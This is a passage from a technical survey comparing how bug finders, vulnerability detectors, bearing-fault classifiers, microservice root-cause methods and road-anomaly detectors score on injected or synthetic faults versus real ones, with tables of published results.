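Unlike a test suite, which is written or generated for one program, the detectors described from here on look for bugs in unseen programs. They are older tools, with fuzzers from 2016 to 2020 and neural networks from about 2018 to 2022, so their scores don't show what current AI models can find. They are useful here because researchers ran the same tools on injected and real bugs, or on test sets with very different amounts of sound code.

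Fuzzing means running a program on many automatically altered inputs and watching for crashes. A fuzzer might take a valid image file, change a few bytes, open the result in an image viewer and repeat this millions of times. Most fuzzers also record which parts of the program each input reaches, and they build further inputs from the ones that reach new parts.

Researchers often compare fuzzers on bugs from LAVA, an automatic bug injector. LAVA runs a program on a sample input and looks for input bytes that the program reads but hardly uses. It then adds code at a point on the path the program took. This code corrupts memory if those bytes hold a particular number. Every bug comes with an input that triggers it, so the testers know a fuzzer could find it.

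Bundt, Fasano and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Synthetic Bugs*, ran eight fuzzers on twenty programs with injected bugs, most of them from LAVA, using over 80 years of processor time. The fuzzers found many of the injected bugs. The median time to find one was about a minute in the easier programs of LAVA's best-known collection, and around three hours for the hardest group of newer LAVA bugs, which is still short for a fuzzing run. Three of the programs also contained at least 50 publicly reported real bugs, and the fuzzers found none of them.

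Bundt and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to where the bugs were. They defined the main path of a program as the steps between blocks of code that fuzzers typically reached within an hour. In the three programs with known real bugs, 172 of the 204 injected bugs were at most one step away from the main path, because LAVA can only insert bugs along a path that it has already observed the program take. The real bugs were deeper. In file, a tool that identifies file types, every injected bug was within one step of the main path, but two real bugs that the researchers examined lay behind at least two functions that were off it. In the database program SQLite, 34% of the code blocks that run when its known real bugs occur were never reached by any fuzzer.

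Distance matters so much because the effort of finding bugs rises exponentially as they get farther from code that the fuzzer has already covered, according to evidence cited by Bundt and colleagues. For bugs right beside the main path, the effort rises only linearly. A fuzzer with ten times the computing power might therefore look much better on injected bugs but hardly any better on real ones.

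The score of zero out of 50 nevertheless makes the fuzzers look worse than they were. Most of the real bugs corrupt memory without an immediate crash, and finding them requires a checking tool that the researchers had left off because LAVA's bugs crash without it. In the network program tcpdump, 17 of the real bugs could occur only with command-line options that the experiment did not use. The programs had also been through years of fuzzing, which had presumably removed most of the bugs that fuzzers find easily. Earlier academic fuzzers had discovered the real bugs in SQLite and file. In a separate experiment, improved versions of two of the eight fuzzers occasionally found three of the four real bugs in file.

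Years of earlier fuzzing complicate any test on real faults. A known bug in a well-tested program is one that earlier detectors missed for a long time, so it is harder to find than the average bug programmers make. Whether this makes the comparison unfair depends on its purpose, because someone fuzzing a mature program will face these leftover bugs, while someone fuzzing a new program will also meet easy ones.

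LAVA's injection method also left an artefact, because it wrote the numbers that trigger the bugs into the program as constants. AFL, one of the eight fuzzers, found only 15 of 861 injected bugs in one-day runs when it had to guess these numbers, each of which has over four billion possible values. When the researchers gave it a list of all the constants in the program, it found 655. Real bugs seldom depend on one exact number in this way, so such a list should help much less with them.

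Newer versions of LAVA were meant to remove this weakness by making the trigger depend on a formula with three input values. Some fuzzers got around this by setting two of the values to 0 or 1, which reduced the formula to a single unknown again, so the added complexity did not make the injected bugs much more like real ones.

QSYM, which works out mathematically what input would satisfy a condition in the program, found the most injected bugs in 10 of 16 programs. No fuzzer found any of the real bugs, so the experiment does not show whether the fuzzers would rank the same way on real bugs. Bundt and colleagues still consider injected bugs useful for studying fuzzers' strengths and weaknesses, but advise against using the easiest collections.

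### Bug detectors trained on injected bugs

Fuzzers have to run a program to find a bug, but a neural network can estimate whether code contains one without running it. Training the network takes many examples of buggy code, which researchers commonly create by injecting bugs into correct functions. *On Distribution Shift in Learning-based Bug Detectors* (He, Beurer-Kellner and Vechev, 2022) shows how such a detector performs on real code.

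One kind of bug they studied is the wrong variable, where a programmer should have used a different variable available at the same point. They trained CuBERT, a language model for source code, on Python functions, half of which contained an injected bug of this kind. Then they tested it in three steps.

The detector was close to perfect on a test set made in the same way as its training data. When real bugs from GitHub replaced the injected ones, precision fell by 7 percentage points and recall by 56. Adding a large amount of correct code, as in a real project, then reduced precision to 3%.

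The steps separate two causes that would have been combined in a single test on real software. Adding sound code can't affect recall, so recall fell because the bugs changed. Precision fell mostly because the base rate, the share of functions that are buggy, fell.

Another result in the same paper lets us check this with the precision formula. He and colleagues tested a similar detector, also trained only on injected bugs, on 336 real wrong-variable bugs among 61,539 sound functions. Its recall was 35.4% and its precision 3.4%, so it found 119 bugs and raised about 3,350 false alarms, a false positive rate of about 5.4%. With equal numbers of buggy and sound functions, the same recall and false positive rate would give a precision of 87%. If the detector had found all 336 bugs at the same false positive rate, its precision would still have been only 9%. Training on more realistic bugs could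 have improved its recall, but most of its warnings would still have been false unless that training also reduced the false alarms.

The researchers kept only real bugs that fitted fixed patterns, so every real bug in the test was a wrong variable, like the injected ones. The loss of recall must therefore come from differences among wrong-variable bugs, not from novelty. He and colleagues chose the bugs they injected at random from all the possible ones. Programmers are probably more likely to confuse two variables that look plausible in each other's place, and such mistakes are harder to spot.

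Their remedy is to train the detector on about 147,000 injected bugs first, then on 626 real ones among 118,888 correct functions. They did the same for wrong operators, such as "less than" in place of "less than or equal to", with 872 real bugs. The table shows the results on real bugs in projects the detector had not seen, both for the full method and for four variants that show which part of it matters.

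| Training data | Wrong variable: precision | Wrong variable: recall | Wrong operator: precision | Wrong operator: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Injected bugs only, half of functions buggy | 3.4% | 35.4% | 9.7% | 49.1% |
| Real bugs only, with much sound code | no warnings | 0% | 47.7% | 25.9% |
| Injected and real bugs mixed in one phase | 5.7% | 24.1% | 13.0% | 41.6% |
| Injected bugs, then injected bugs with much sound code | 35.6% | 6.3% | 26.9% | 5.9% |
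| Injected bugs, then real bugs with much sound code | 64.8% | 13.7% | 52.3% | 44.0% |

For wrong operators, the second training phase, on real bugs, raised precision from 9.7% to 52.3% and lowered recall by only 5 points. For wrong variables, it reduced false alarms from about 3,350 to 25, but also reduced the number of bugs found from 119 to 46. Part of this change occurred because the detector became stricter and flagged fewer functions. Strictness doesn't explain all of it, because average precision, which takes all thresholds into account, was three to four times as high as with training on injected bugs alone or on the mixture.

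The last two rows differ only in whether the bugs in the second phase were injected or real. Using a few hundred real bugs instead of more injected ones doubled recall for wrong variables, raised it more than sevenfold for wrong operators, and improved precision. Without any injected bugs, however, the wrong-variable detector never flagged anything, and the wrong-operator detector had much lower recall. Injected bugs were therefore useful for training here, even though a test on them would have been badly misleading.

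He and colleagues also tried BugLab, in which one network learns which bugs to inject while another learns to find them. With a different type of detector, training on BugLab's bugs instead of random ones increased recall on real wrong-variable bugs from 36% to 51%. It also increased false alarms, from roughly 15% to 24% of sound functions, so some of the gain may only come from flagging more code. Precision was near 1% in both cases.

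### Vulnerability detectors on real projects

Researchers have trained many neural networks to find vulnerabilities, which are bugs that an attacker can exploit. Chakraborty, Krishna and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Learning based Vulnerability Detection*, tested four such detectors on two data sets of real code. One came from the browser Chromium and the Linux distribution Debian, and the other from the video software FFmpeg and the system emulator QEMU. They compared their results with the published ones using F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is high only if both are.

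The detectors' F1 scores fell by an average of about 73% from their published values. VulDeePecker, for example, had a published F1 of 85.4% on a collection that included artificial examples, but scored 12.2% on the Chromium and Debian code. When the researchers retrained the detectors on real vulnerabilities, the average drop was still 54%, and VulDeePecker scored only 15.7%.

Injected bugs do not account for the whole 73% drop. One of the four detectors, Devign, was trained on real vulnerabilities in FFmpeg and QEMU, yet its F1 fell from a published 73.3% to 16.7% on Chromium and Debian. Its precision there was 10.7%, hardly better than flagging functions at random, since 9.2% of them were vulnerable. Moving to other projects with a smaller share of vulnerable code was enough to make a detector trained on real bugs perform badly.

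Duplicate samples also inflated the published scores. After the detectors processed the data, stripping out details such as variable names, 62% to 69% of the samples in three of the older training collections were duplicates, compared with 9% to 26% in the two real data sets. When a duplicate appears in both the training and the test data, a detector can classify it correctly from memory alone. Artificial examples are especially likely to be duplicates because people write them from simple templates.

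Chakraborty and colleagues then looked at which parts of the code the detectors relied on. One detector correctly flagged a function but gave the most weight to lines near the top, which were unrelated to the vulnerability further down. The researchers found this repeatedly in detectors that treat code as a plain sequence of words and symbols, and they attribute it to accidental features of the training data. Detectors that rely on such features are unlikely to be as accurate on another project.

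They also built their own detector, ReVeal, which represents how data and control flow through a program and trains on real vulnerabilities. It reached an F1 of 41% on Chromium and Debian, with 31% precision and 61% recall. That was better than the other four but still far below the older detectors' published scores.

*Revisiting the Performance of Deep Learning-Based Vulnerability Detection on Realistic Datasets* (Chakraborty, Arumugam and colleagues, 2024) later tested ReVeal in a similar way, on a new dataset called Real-Vul. The paper comes from a different group, although its first author shares a surname with ReVeal's first author. Earlier datasets mostly took their non-vulnerable functions from the same code changes as the vulnerable ones. Real-Vul includes the entire code of ten projects, because someone scanning a project would scan all of it. Its test set has 1,110 vulnerable functions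 and 913,249 others, so about one function in 800 is vulnerable.

The group ran four detectors on this set, all trained on real vulnerabilities. Recall was between 80% and 90%, but precision was between 1% and 10%. LineVul's precision fell from 96% on its original data to 1%, and it raised more than 114,000 false alarms. Some of these may have been vulnerabilities that nobody has reported yet, so the researchers call the other functions "uncertain" instead of sound, but probably not many were. Although no injected bugs were involved, this drop resembles the last step of the test by He and colleagues, in which adding sound code sharply reduced precision.

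The high recall is weaker evidence than it would otherwise be, because LineVul and one of the other detectors had probably seen many of the test cases before. Both had trained on Big-Vul, the older collection from which Real-Vul takes its vulnerable functions. In another experiment, the group trained the detectors only on vulnerabilities that developers had fixed earlier and tested them on later ones, using equal numbers of vulnerable and other functions in training. LineVul's recall was 99%, but the other three detectors' recalls were 53%, 45% and 32%. Splitting the data by date is closer to real use, where a detector has to find vulnerabilities that were unknown when it was trained.

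Training on the realistic proportions made the detectors worse. LineVul and another detector, DeepWukong, then flagged no vulnerabilities, yet they still classified 99% of the functions correctly because almost none were vulnerable. The same problem arose for He and colleagues with wrong-variable bugs when they left the injected bugs out of training. A test set needs sound code in realistic amounts, but in training that much sound code can outweigh the few faults unless the detector has already learned what a fault looks like.

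### Scanning current code

All of these tests use known bugs. He and colleagues also ran their detectors, after the second phase of training, on the latest versions of more than a thousand GitHub projects. For each row of the table below, they sorted 100 random warnings by hand into bugs, other code quality problems and false alarms.

| Kind of warning | Total warnings | Bugs per 100 | Quality problems per 100 | False alarms per 100 |
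|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong variable | 427 | 50 | 10 | 40 |
| Wrong operator | 2,102 | 6 | 80 | 14 |
| Wrong operator, without common style warnings | 255 | 37 | 11 | 52 |
| Swapped arguments | 203 | 17 | 3 | 80 |

Half of the wrong-variable warnings were bugs, a large improvement on earlier detectors trained only on injected bugs, which had a precision of 2% to 10% in scans of this type. The result is also fairly close to the 65% precision in the test on labelled bugs. The wrong-operator detector's precision is 86% if quality problems count as correct warnings, but 6% if they don't. Most of those problems were comparisons that break Python's style conventions and rarely cause an error. The detector had learned to flag them because developers had repaired similar code, and the researchers' method of collecting real bugs had counted those repairs as bug fixes. Collecting real bugs can therefore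 put mistaken labels into the training data, even though those bugs carry no trace of injection.

For swapped arguments, where a programmer passes values to a function in the wrong order, the detector mostly found mistakes in calls to functions from well-known libraries. Most of its false alarms involved functions specific to one project and absent from training.

The scan can't measure recall because nobody knows how many bugs the projects contain. On the labelled test set, the most precise wrong-variable detector missed 86% of the real bugs.

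## Machine and operations experiments: artificial damage against natural failure

Software researchers can recover a natural fault by undoing its fix, but engineers who test machine monitors have no comparable archive of past faults. Maintenance staff replace a ball bearing once they notice damage, so engineers mostly damage good bearings on purpose or wear them out quickly on a test rig.

### How a damaged bearing vibrates

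A ball bearing has an inner ring that turns with the shaft, an outer ring that usually stays still, and balls that roll between them. If a ring has a small pit, every ball that rolls over it causes a slight knock. For n balls of diameter d, whose centres lie on a circle of diameter D, and a shaft that turns f times a second, the number of knocks per second is

- (n/2) × f × (1 − d/D) for a pit in the outer ring;
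- (n/2) × f × (1 + d/D) for a pit in the inner ring.

In *Condition Monitoring of Bearing Damage in Electromechanical Drive Systems*, Lessmeier, Kimotho and colleagues used bearings with eight balls, each 6.75 mm across, on a circle 28.55 mm across. At 25 turns a second, the formulas give about 76 knocks a second for damage to the outer ring and 124 for damage to the inner. The researchers found clear peaks at these rates in recordings of two damaged bearings, using envelope analysis, which measures how the strength of the vibration rises and falls.

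Wear or corrosion over a large area is harder to recognise because it causes vibration at many frequencies at once, which is difficult to separate from noise. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Learning Algorithms for Bearing Fault Diagnostics*, add that early damage may not show up at the calculated rates, and that several faults in one bearing can alter each other's signals. A monitor that detects regular knocks is therefore best suited to a single small pit, which is also the easiest damage to make on purpose.

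### The Paderborn bearings

Lessmeier and colleagues published their recordings in 2016 as the Paderborn dataset. It covers six healthy bearings, 12 with artificial damage and 14 with damage from accelerated lifetime tests. All the bearings are of the same type and were recorded on the same rig.

The researchers made the artificial damage in three ways. They cut a sharp trench 0.25 mm long into two of the bearings with electric discharge machining, which removes metal with sparks. They drilled holes 0.9 to 3 mm wide in three others. On the remaining seven, they used a handheld electric engraver to make irregular, shallower marks that look more like natural pits. They expected the trenches and holes to correspond poorly to real damage because their edges are abrupt.

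In the lifetime tests, 108 bearings ran under a heavier load than usual, with oil too thin to lubricate them properly. Eighteen developed damage. Most of it was pitting from metal fatigue, and nearly all the rest was dents from debris.

| | Artificial damage | Lifetime damage |
|---|---|---|
| Bearings in the dataset | 12 | 14 |
| With repeated or multiple damage | 0 | 8 |
| With damage spread over more than a ball's diameter | 0 | 3 |

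Based on the second row alone, the total variation distance between the two groups is at least 8/14, or 0.57. A detector that recognised only single damaged spots could catch all the artificial damage but only 43% of the lifetime damage.

Lifetime damage is itself a proxy for damage in service. The international standard for bearing damage lists six main modes: fatigue, wear, corrosion, electrical erosion, plastic deformation and fracture. The 14 bearings show only fatigue and plastic deformation, and none has a damaged ball. A detector could do well on all of them and still miss corrosion. Lessmeier and colleagues avoided bearings from industry because these come in many sizes, run under irregular conditions and seldom stay in place until they fail.

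Other bearing datasets are also loosely called "natural". Zhang and colleagues list PRONOSTIA under natural faults, although they describe it as an accelerated test. They list another dataset in which bearings ran continuously for 30 days under a load of 6,000 pounds before a defect appeared. Nobody cut those defects into the bearings, but few machines in service run under such conditions.

The Paderborn dataset's 1,120 recordings of lifetime damage come from only 14 bearings, and recordings of the same bearing are far from independent. Paderborn University's *Data Sets and Download* lists 20 four-second recordings of each bearing under each of four operating conditions. Even if a detector caught all 14 damaged bearings, the result would justify 95% confidence only that its recall is above about 81%, and only for damage from tests like these.

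### From artificial damage to lifetime damage

Lessmeier and colleagues found that their classifiers' accuracy depended on whether they were trained on artificial or lifetime damage. According to *Towards a more realistic evaluation of machine learning models* (Vieira, Bauler and colleagues, 2025), the original study reached 98.3% when it trained classifiers on lifetime damage in some bearings and tested them on lifetime damage in others, but classifiers trained on artificial damage did poorly on lifetime damage. Vieira, Bauler and colleagues could not reproduce the 98.3%.

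In the more recent *Leakage-Safe, Reproducible Benchmarking for Vibration-Based Fault Diagnosis*, Knap, Jachymczyk and Lalik trained eight kinds of classifier on artificial damage and tested them on lifetime damage. The classifiers labelled each bearing as healthy, damaged on the inner ring or damaged on the outer ring. Guessing would give a macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the three labels, of about 0.33. The best neural network averaged 0.64 over three training runs, and logistic regression, a much simpler method, scored 0.63.

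Knap and colleagues ran similar tests that changed other things between training and testing. Some used the Case Western Reserve University bearing dataset, the most popular in the field, in which all the damage comes from electric discharge machining.

| Difference between training and test data | Dataset | Possible answers | Best macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motor load and speed, same artificially damaged bearings | Case Western | 4 | 1.00 |
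| Larger artificial faults, in other bearings | Case Western | 3 | 0.51 |
| Lifetime damage instead of artificial damage | Paderborn | 3 | 0.64 |
| Unseen bearings, after training on both kinds of damage | Paderborn | 4 | 0.36 |

Transfer from artificial to lifetime damage was thus only partial, but this doesn't show that the artificial origin was the cause. The classifiers also did badly when they were trained on artificial damage and tested on larger artificial damage, and when they were trained on both artificial and lifetime damage and tested on new bearings. A test on lifetime damage always involves new damaged bearings, so its score combines the effects of new bearings and a different origin. To separate these effects, researchers would have to test the same classifier on unseen bearings with artificial damage and on unseen bearings with lifetime damage of matching size and position.

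The rows are only roughly comparable because some tests had three possible answers and others had four. The last test also used only four bearings, one for each answer, so a single unusual bearing could ruin the score for its group. The test on lifetime damage included only one healthy bearing, which had run for over 50 hours, while the healthy bearings in training had run for 19 or fewer. One bearing is very little evidence of how many false alarms a factory would get.

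These scores measure diagnosis, which is harder than detection. A classifier loses points for mistaking inner-ring damage for outer-ring damage, even though its output would still be good enough for a maintenance team that only needed an alarm. Recall for damage of any kind may therefore be higher than the 0.64 score.

The neural networks ranked very differently on artificial faults and lifetime damage. In single training runs, the simplest of the four network types was the best on the larger artificial faults in the Case Western test, at 0.52, and the worst on lifetime damage, at 0.26. The network that did best on lifetime damage, at 0.65, scored 0.25 on the larger artificial faults. The two tests used different rigs, so the origin of the damage is not the only possible explanation. Logistic regression, by contrast, was the best of the four classical methods in both tests.

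The choice of method can also improve transfer substantially, from 0.26 to 0.65. The best network uses a spectrogram, which shows how the strength of each frequency changes over time, while the worst uses the raw vibration signal. The difference in input can't fully explain the gap, because another network that used the raw signal scored 0.64.

### When the same bearing is in training and test data

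Scores near 100% are common in research on bearing faults. Vieira and colleagues examined 18 papers from 2025, all of which reported scores of at least 94%. Eight split their recordings at random, and nine split them by operating condition, such as motor load. Both methods put recordings of the same bearing in both the training and test data. The remaining paper did not explain its split.

This is a form of data leakage, in which a classifier benefits during testing from information it would not have in real use. Every bearing has its own vibration pattern, which depends on small differences in manufacture and mounting. If a classifier has learned that a particular bearing has a damaged inner ring, it can correctly classify another recording of that bearing without recognising the damage.

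To measure the effect, Vieira and colleagues trained a neural network on Paderborn recordings and changed only the test data, leaving out all the artificial damage. The table shows the AUROC for three forms of input, averaged over inner-ring and outer-ring damage.

| Overlap between training and test data | Raw signal | Frequency spectrum | Envelope spectrum |
|---|---|---|---|
| No bearing in common | 0.54 | 0.61 | 0.77 |
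| Same bearings, different operating condition | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.88 |
| Same bearings and condition, new recording | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

When the training and test data shared no bearings, the network performed close to chance on the raw signal. The envelope spectrum, which brings out the regular knocks, was clearly the best input for new bearings. Splitting the data by operating condition hid this advantage because the same bearings appeared in both sets, and a researcher using that split would have preferred the ordinary spectrum.

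Artificial damage did not cause the inflation in this experiment, because all the damaged bearings came from lifetime tests. Readers of the literature can easily confuse this inflation with the effect of using artificial damage. If a detector scores 99% on artificial damage in bearings it has already seen and 64% on lifetime damage in new bearings, much of that drop might also have occurred on new bearings with artificial damage.

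Even with careful tuning, the network trained on lifetime damage was not reliable on unseen bearings. With the envelope spectrum, its average AUROC was 0.80. To catch 90% of inner-ring damage, it had to flag 24% of the recordings without such damage, and for outer-ring damage the figure was 60%. Training on more bearings helped in all the datasets that Vieira and colleagues tested. On one of them, they kept the total amount of training fixed, so the gain there came from the variety of bearings. A team with money for more test damage would therefore probably do better to spread it over many bearings than to record a few for longer.

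The Case Western data also include only one pair of healthy bearings, so a classifier can separate healthy from damaged recordings by recognising that pair. Jiao, Zhao and colleagues (2020) warn in *A comprehensive review on convolutional neural network in machine fault diagnosis* that many of the machined faults in this dataset are easy to detect and that good results on them can create false confidence.

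### Injected failures in cloud services

Operators of large websites also have few labelled failures, but they can inject faults more easily than a bearing laboratory. Many websites consist of microservices, small programs that each do one job, such as handling payments, and call one another over a network. Engineers can overload one service's processor, use up its memory or delay its messages, then record how the whole system reacts.

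Much of this research concerns root cause analysis, finding the service where a failure began, rather than detecting the failure. A root cause method starts from a failure already detected and ranks services by how likely they are to be its source, so its score doesn't measure missed failures or false alarms. Pham (2026), in *Anomaly Detection and Root Cause Analysis for Microservice Systems*, criticises most existing methods for assuming that detection has already worked.

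*Root Cause Analysis for Microservices based on Causal Inference* (Pham, Ha and Zhang, 2024) compared 21 root cause analysis methods on simulated data and on running software. The simulated data came from two programs, one published with the earlier method RCD and the other with CIRCA. Each program creates a random network of causes and effects, generates data from it and then disturbs one variable. The running software consisted of demonstration applications, including Online Boutique, a shop with 12 services, and Train Ticket, a booking site with 64. The researchers injected five faults into these applications: processor overload, a memory leak, disk stress, network delay and lost messages.

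Each method's score is how often the true cause was among its top k suspects, averaged over k from 1 to 5. The table gives scores for some of the methods. The simulated networks have 50 variables, and the scores for the two applications are averages over the five faults.

| Method | Simulated data, RCD's program | Simulated data, CIRCA's program | Online Boutique | Train Ticket |
|---|---|---|---|---|
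| BARO | 0.05 | 0.87 | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| NSigma | 0.06 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.79 |
| RCD | 0.62 | 0.05 | 0.63 | 0.12 |
| CausalRCA | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.82 | 0.25 |
| Random choice | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.25 | 0.07 |

RCD did well on data from its own simulation program but no better than chance on data from CIRCA's. CausalRCA failed on both simulations but worked well on Online Boutique. A team choosing a method by its results on CIRCA's simulation would have picked BARO or NSigma, which were also the best of these methods on the applications, while a team using RCD's simulation would have picked RCD.

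How each program injects faults probably explains much of this. RCD's program generates whole numbers from 0 to 5 and injects a fault by changing the probabilities of one variable. Pham and colleagues point out that real failures often appear as a surge, for example in processor use. BARO and NSigma flag values far outside their normal range, so they suit surges but not subtle changes in probability.

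Pham and colleagues also injected the faults in the applications they call real systems. Their comparison shows that simulated faults can be a poor guide to faults injected into running software. It doesn't show how the methods would perform on natural failures, which might have causes outside the list of five, such as a mistaken configuration change.

Injection also provides the exact time the fault began, which a natural failure doesn't. Pham and colleagues repeated their tests with a start time 60 seconds too late. NSigma's average on Train Ticket fell from 0.79 to 0.05, slightly below chance, while BARO's stayed at 0.82. The late start time meant that a minute of faulty data counted as normal. NSigma measures change against the mean and standard deviation of the normal period, which extreme values distort, while BARO uses the median and interquartile range, which they hardly affect. NSigma's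 high score on injected faults therefore depended on a precise start time, which a working detector may not provide.

Rankings of methods can change even between two sets of injected faults in the same software. *What a Pooled Leaderboard Does Not Say* (Hu, Liu and Fu, 2026) compared methods on two separately collected releases of data from Online Boutique, Train Ticket and a third application. Of the 18 comparisons repeated on the second release, six reversed. Five of those involved BARO, which often ranked first a disk measurement that was missing from the first release.

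The size of a method's lead partly predicted such trouble. Within each benchmark, Hu and colleagues compared one published method's average lead over another with how much that lead varied between systems. Of the 15 leads larger than this variation, 14 held on every system, while six of the eight smaller than it reversed on at least one. A team can make this check with injected faults alone, but it covers only differences between the systems in the benchmark.

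BARO's score also depended on the choice of input. For Train Ticket, the first release offers about 200 summary measurements per failure or a raw export of more than 1,000. On the same injected failures, BARO scored 0.78 with the summary and 0.26 with the raw export.

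## Image experiments: pasted objects and synthetic corruptions against real scenes

Images allow a more direct comparison than bearings do. A researcher can paste a picture of a sheep into one street photograph and take another of a real box placed on a street, then run the same detector on both images. Research on self-driving cars has produced many such comparisons since 2019.

### Pasted and real objects on the road

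The camera software of a self-driving car often includes a segmentation network, which assigns each pixel to one of a fixed list of classes, such as road, car or person. The network assigns these classes even to objects of a kind it has never seen. In *The Fishyscapes Benchmark*, Blum, Sarlin and colleagues (2019) give the example of a network that confidently labels a tiger as a person. They built test sets for detectors that score every pixel and should give high scores only to unknown objects.

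To make *Fishyscapes Static*, researchers cut twelve kinds of object, including cows, sofas and aeroplanes, out of a general photograph collection and pasted them into street scenes from Cityscapes, the dataset used to train the segmentation networks. Size and position were random, although birds appeared more often in the upper half of the image and mammals in the lower half. The researchers then adjusted each object to match the look of the street scene and added artificial fog to some images.

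*Fishyscapes Lost & Found* contains photographs of real objects on real streets, which an earlier team took with the same camera setup as Cityscapes. Blum and colleagues removed scenes in which the supposed hazard was a child or a bicycle, because Cityscapes includes both. They used the remaining scenes partly to identify detectors that respond to traces of pasting instead of the object.

Their main measure is average precision (AP), a detector's precision averaged over all levels of recall, which corresponds to the area under the precision-recall curve. Random guessing gets an AP equal to the share of pixels that are anomalous. They also report the false positive rate at the threshold where recall reaches 95%.

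*Pixel-wise Anomaly Detection in Complex Driving Scenes* (Di Biase, Blum and colleagues, 2021) compared its detector, SynBoost, with six others on test images whose labels the organisers keep hidden. The table combines these results with those of Blum and colleagues.

| Method | What raises a pixel's score | AP, pasted | AP, real | False positive rate, pasted | False positive rate, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
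| Outlier Head | Resemblance to outliers seen in training | 84.0% | 30.9% | 10.3% | 22.2% |
| SynBoost | Uncertainty, and mismatch with a redrawn image | 72.6% | 43.2% | 18.8% | 15.8% |
| Embedding density | Features that are rare in normal images | 62.1% | 4.3% | 17.4% | 47.2% |
| Bayesian DeepLab | Disagreement between random variants of the network | 48.7% | 9.8% | 15.5% | 38.5% |
| Dirichlet DeepLab | Unfamiliarity, as estimated by a specially trained network | 31.3% | 34.3% | 84.6% | 47.4% |
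| Image resynthesis | Mismatch with an image redrawn from the labels | 29.6% | 5.7% | 27.1% | 48.1% |
| Softmax entropy | An undecided choice between classes | 15.4% | 2.9% | 39.8% | 44.8% |
| Random guessing | Nothing | 2.5% | 0.3% | 95.0% | 95.0% |

Six of the seven methods have a lower AP on real objects, most of them by a wide margin. Fifteen of the 21 pairs of methods have the same order by AP on both sets, but embedding density drops from third to sixth and Dirichlet DeepLab rises from fifth to second.

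The drop in AP overstates how much worse the detectors are at recognising real objects than pasted ones, because anomalous pixels are about eight times rarer in Lost & Found. For example, SynBoost has a slightly lower false positive rate on real objects, but its calculated precision at 95% recall is only about 2% on them, compared with 11% on pasted objects. Embedding density's false positive rate, however, rises from 17% on pasted objects to 47% on real ones, which the rarity of anomalous pixels can't explain.

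As with the Paderborn bearings, the real test set differs from the injected one in several ways, not only in the absence of pasting. Blum and colleagues attribute the gap to the small size of many Lost & Found objects and to the unfamiliar scenery, which includes industrial areas and large car parks. Some detectors raised many false alarms on that scenery.

*Fishyscapes Web* provides better evidence about pasting. Its researchers paste in new objects from the internet every few months, and between March and June 2019 they improved the blending, for instance by adding blur for motion and distance. Embedding density's AP fell from 78.9% to 41.9%, while softmax entropy stayed at about 24% and Dirichlet DeepLab rose from 27.7% to 43.6%. The objects were also new, but Blum and colleagues link embedding density's drop to the better blending. Much of what embedding density had been detecting was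 probably the injection artefact, and its high score on Static would not have revealed this.

Pasted objects can also mislead a team choosing between versions of one detector. *Dense outlier detection and open-set recognition* (2021) reports a detector whose false positive rate at 95% recall was 5.1% on pasted objects and 76.9% on real ones. A later version, with changes to its training and scoring, had rates of 10.3% on pasted objects and 22.2% on real ones. A team that compared false positive rates on pasted objects alone would have kept the first version.

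### Detectors since 2021

Scores on pasted objects have since come close to the maximum. The figures in the next table come from two papers. *OoDDINO* (Liu, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) presents a detector that first finds suspicious regions and then sets separate thresholds inside and outside them. *LARAD* (2026) presents a detector that looks for things in places where they don't belong. The scores for Mask2Anomaly, UNO and LARAD come from the *LARAD* paper, and the two papers may not have used exactly the same images.

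| Method | Year | AP, pasted objects | AP, real objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| SynBoost | 2021 | 66.4% | 60.6% |
| Meta-OoD | 2021 | 72.9% | 41.3% |
| DenseHybrid | 2022 | 76.2% | 69.8% |
| PEBAL | 2022 | 92.1% | 58.8% |
| RPL | 2023 | 92.5% | 70.6% |
| Mask2Anomaly | 2024 | 95.2% | 46.0% |
| UNO | 2024 | 95.8% | 74.8% |
| OoDDINO | 2025 | 95.3% | 93.1% |
| LARAD | 2026 | 98.0% | 77.8% |

Again, about three quarters of the pairs (27 of 36) keep their order. But scores on pasted objects no longer distinguish between good detectors. Mask2Anomaly, OoDDINO and UNO are within 0.6 points of one another on pasted objects but range from 46% to 93% on real ones. *Vision-Language Feature Alignment for Road Anomaly Segmentation* (2026) describes an improved version of Mask2Anomaly that raised AP on real objects from 46.0% to 69.5%. Its AUROC on pasted objects rose by only 0.4 points, to 98.7%, so testing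 only on pasted objects would have made the improvement look trivial.

OoDDINO scored almost as well on real objects (93.1%) as on pasted ones (95.3%), but Liu and colleagues measured this on the small public validation sets, which have 30 images with pasted objects and 100 with real ones. The public images of real objects may also be easier than the hidden ones, since SynBoost scored 60.6% on the public set and 43.2% on the hidden one.

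The gap has not closed for detectors in general. LARAD, which came a year later, has a false positive rate at 95% recall of 0.04% on pasted objects and 11.6% on real ones. The researchers say LARAD relies on scene layout, which makes it less sensitive to very small, isolated objects.

Training on pasted objects probably contributes to the gap, because a detector can learn to recognise their foreign texture, as *LARAD* warns. *Road-Aware Anomaly Segmentation with Query-Guided Polygons and CLIP in Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes a detector that needs no training on anomalies. In its comparison, detectors trained on pasted objects did best on Static, which the researchers attribute to that set being synthetic. On real objects, the detector without anomaly training had a higher AP (75.0%) than all of them.

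### When the real test set is too narrow

Test sets of real images can still lack variety. In *SegmentMeIfYouCan*, Chan, Lis and colleagues (2021) counted only seven kinds of unknown object and 12 scenes in the validation images of Fishyscapes Lost & Found. The original Lost & Found test set has 1,203 images but only 13 scenes and nine kinds of object, because most of its images are frames from the same few videos. Like the repeated recordings of 14 bearings, these images contain far fewer independent cases than you would expect from their number.

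Chan and colleagues therefore collected two datasets with more variety and kept the labels private so that nobody could tune a detector to them. RoadAnomaly21 has 100 photographs from the internet, each of a different scene, and covers 26 kinds of unknown object, such as animals and unusual vehicles. RoadObstacle21 has 327 photographs, some taken at night or in snow, and covers 31 kinds of object on the road, including stuffed toys, sleighs and tree stumps.

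Several detectors that do well on one real set do badly on another:

- PEBAL has an AP of 58.8% on the public Lost & Found images but 5.0% on RoadObstacle21.
- PixOOD, another road detector, scores 93.6% on Lost & Found but 68.9% on RoadAnomaly21, where it needs a false positive rate of 54% to reach 95% recall.
- Mask2Anomaly scores 46.0% on Lost & Found and 93.3% on RoadObstacle21, although both sets consist mainly of small objects on roads.

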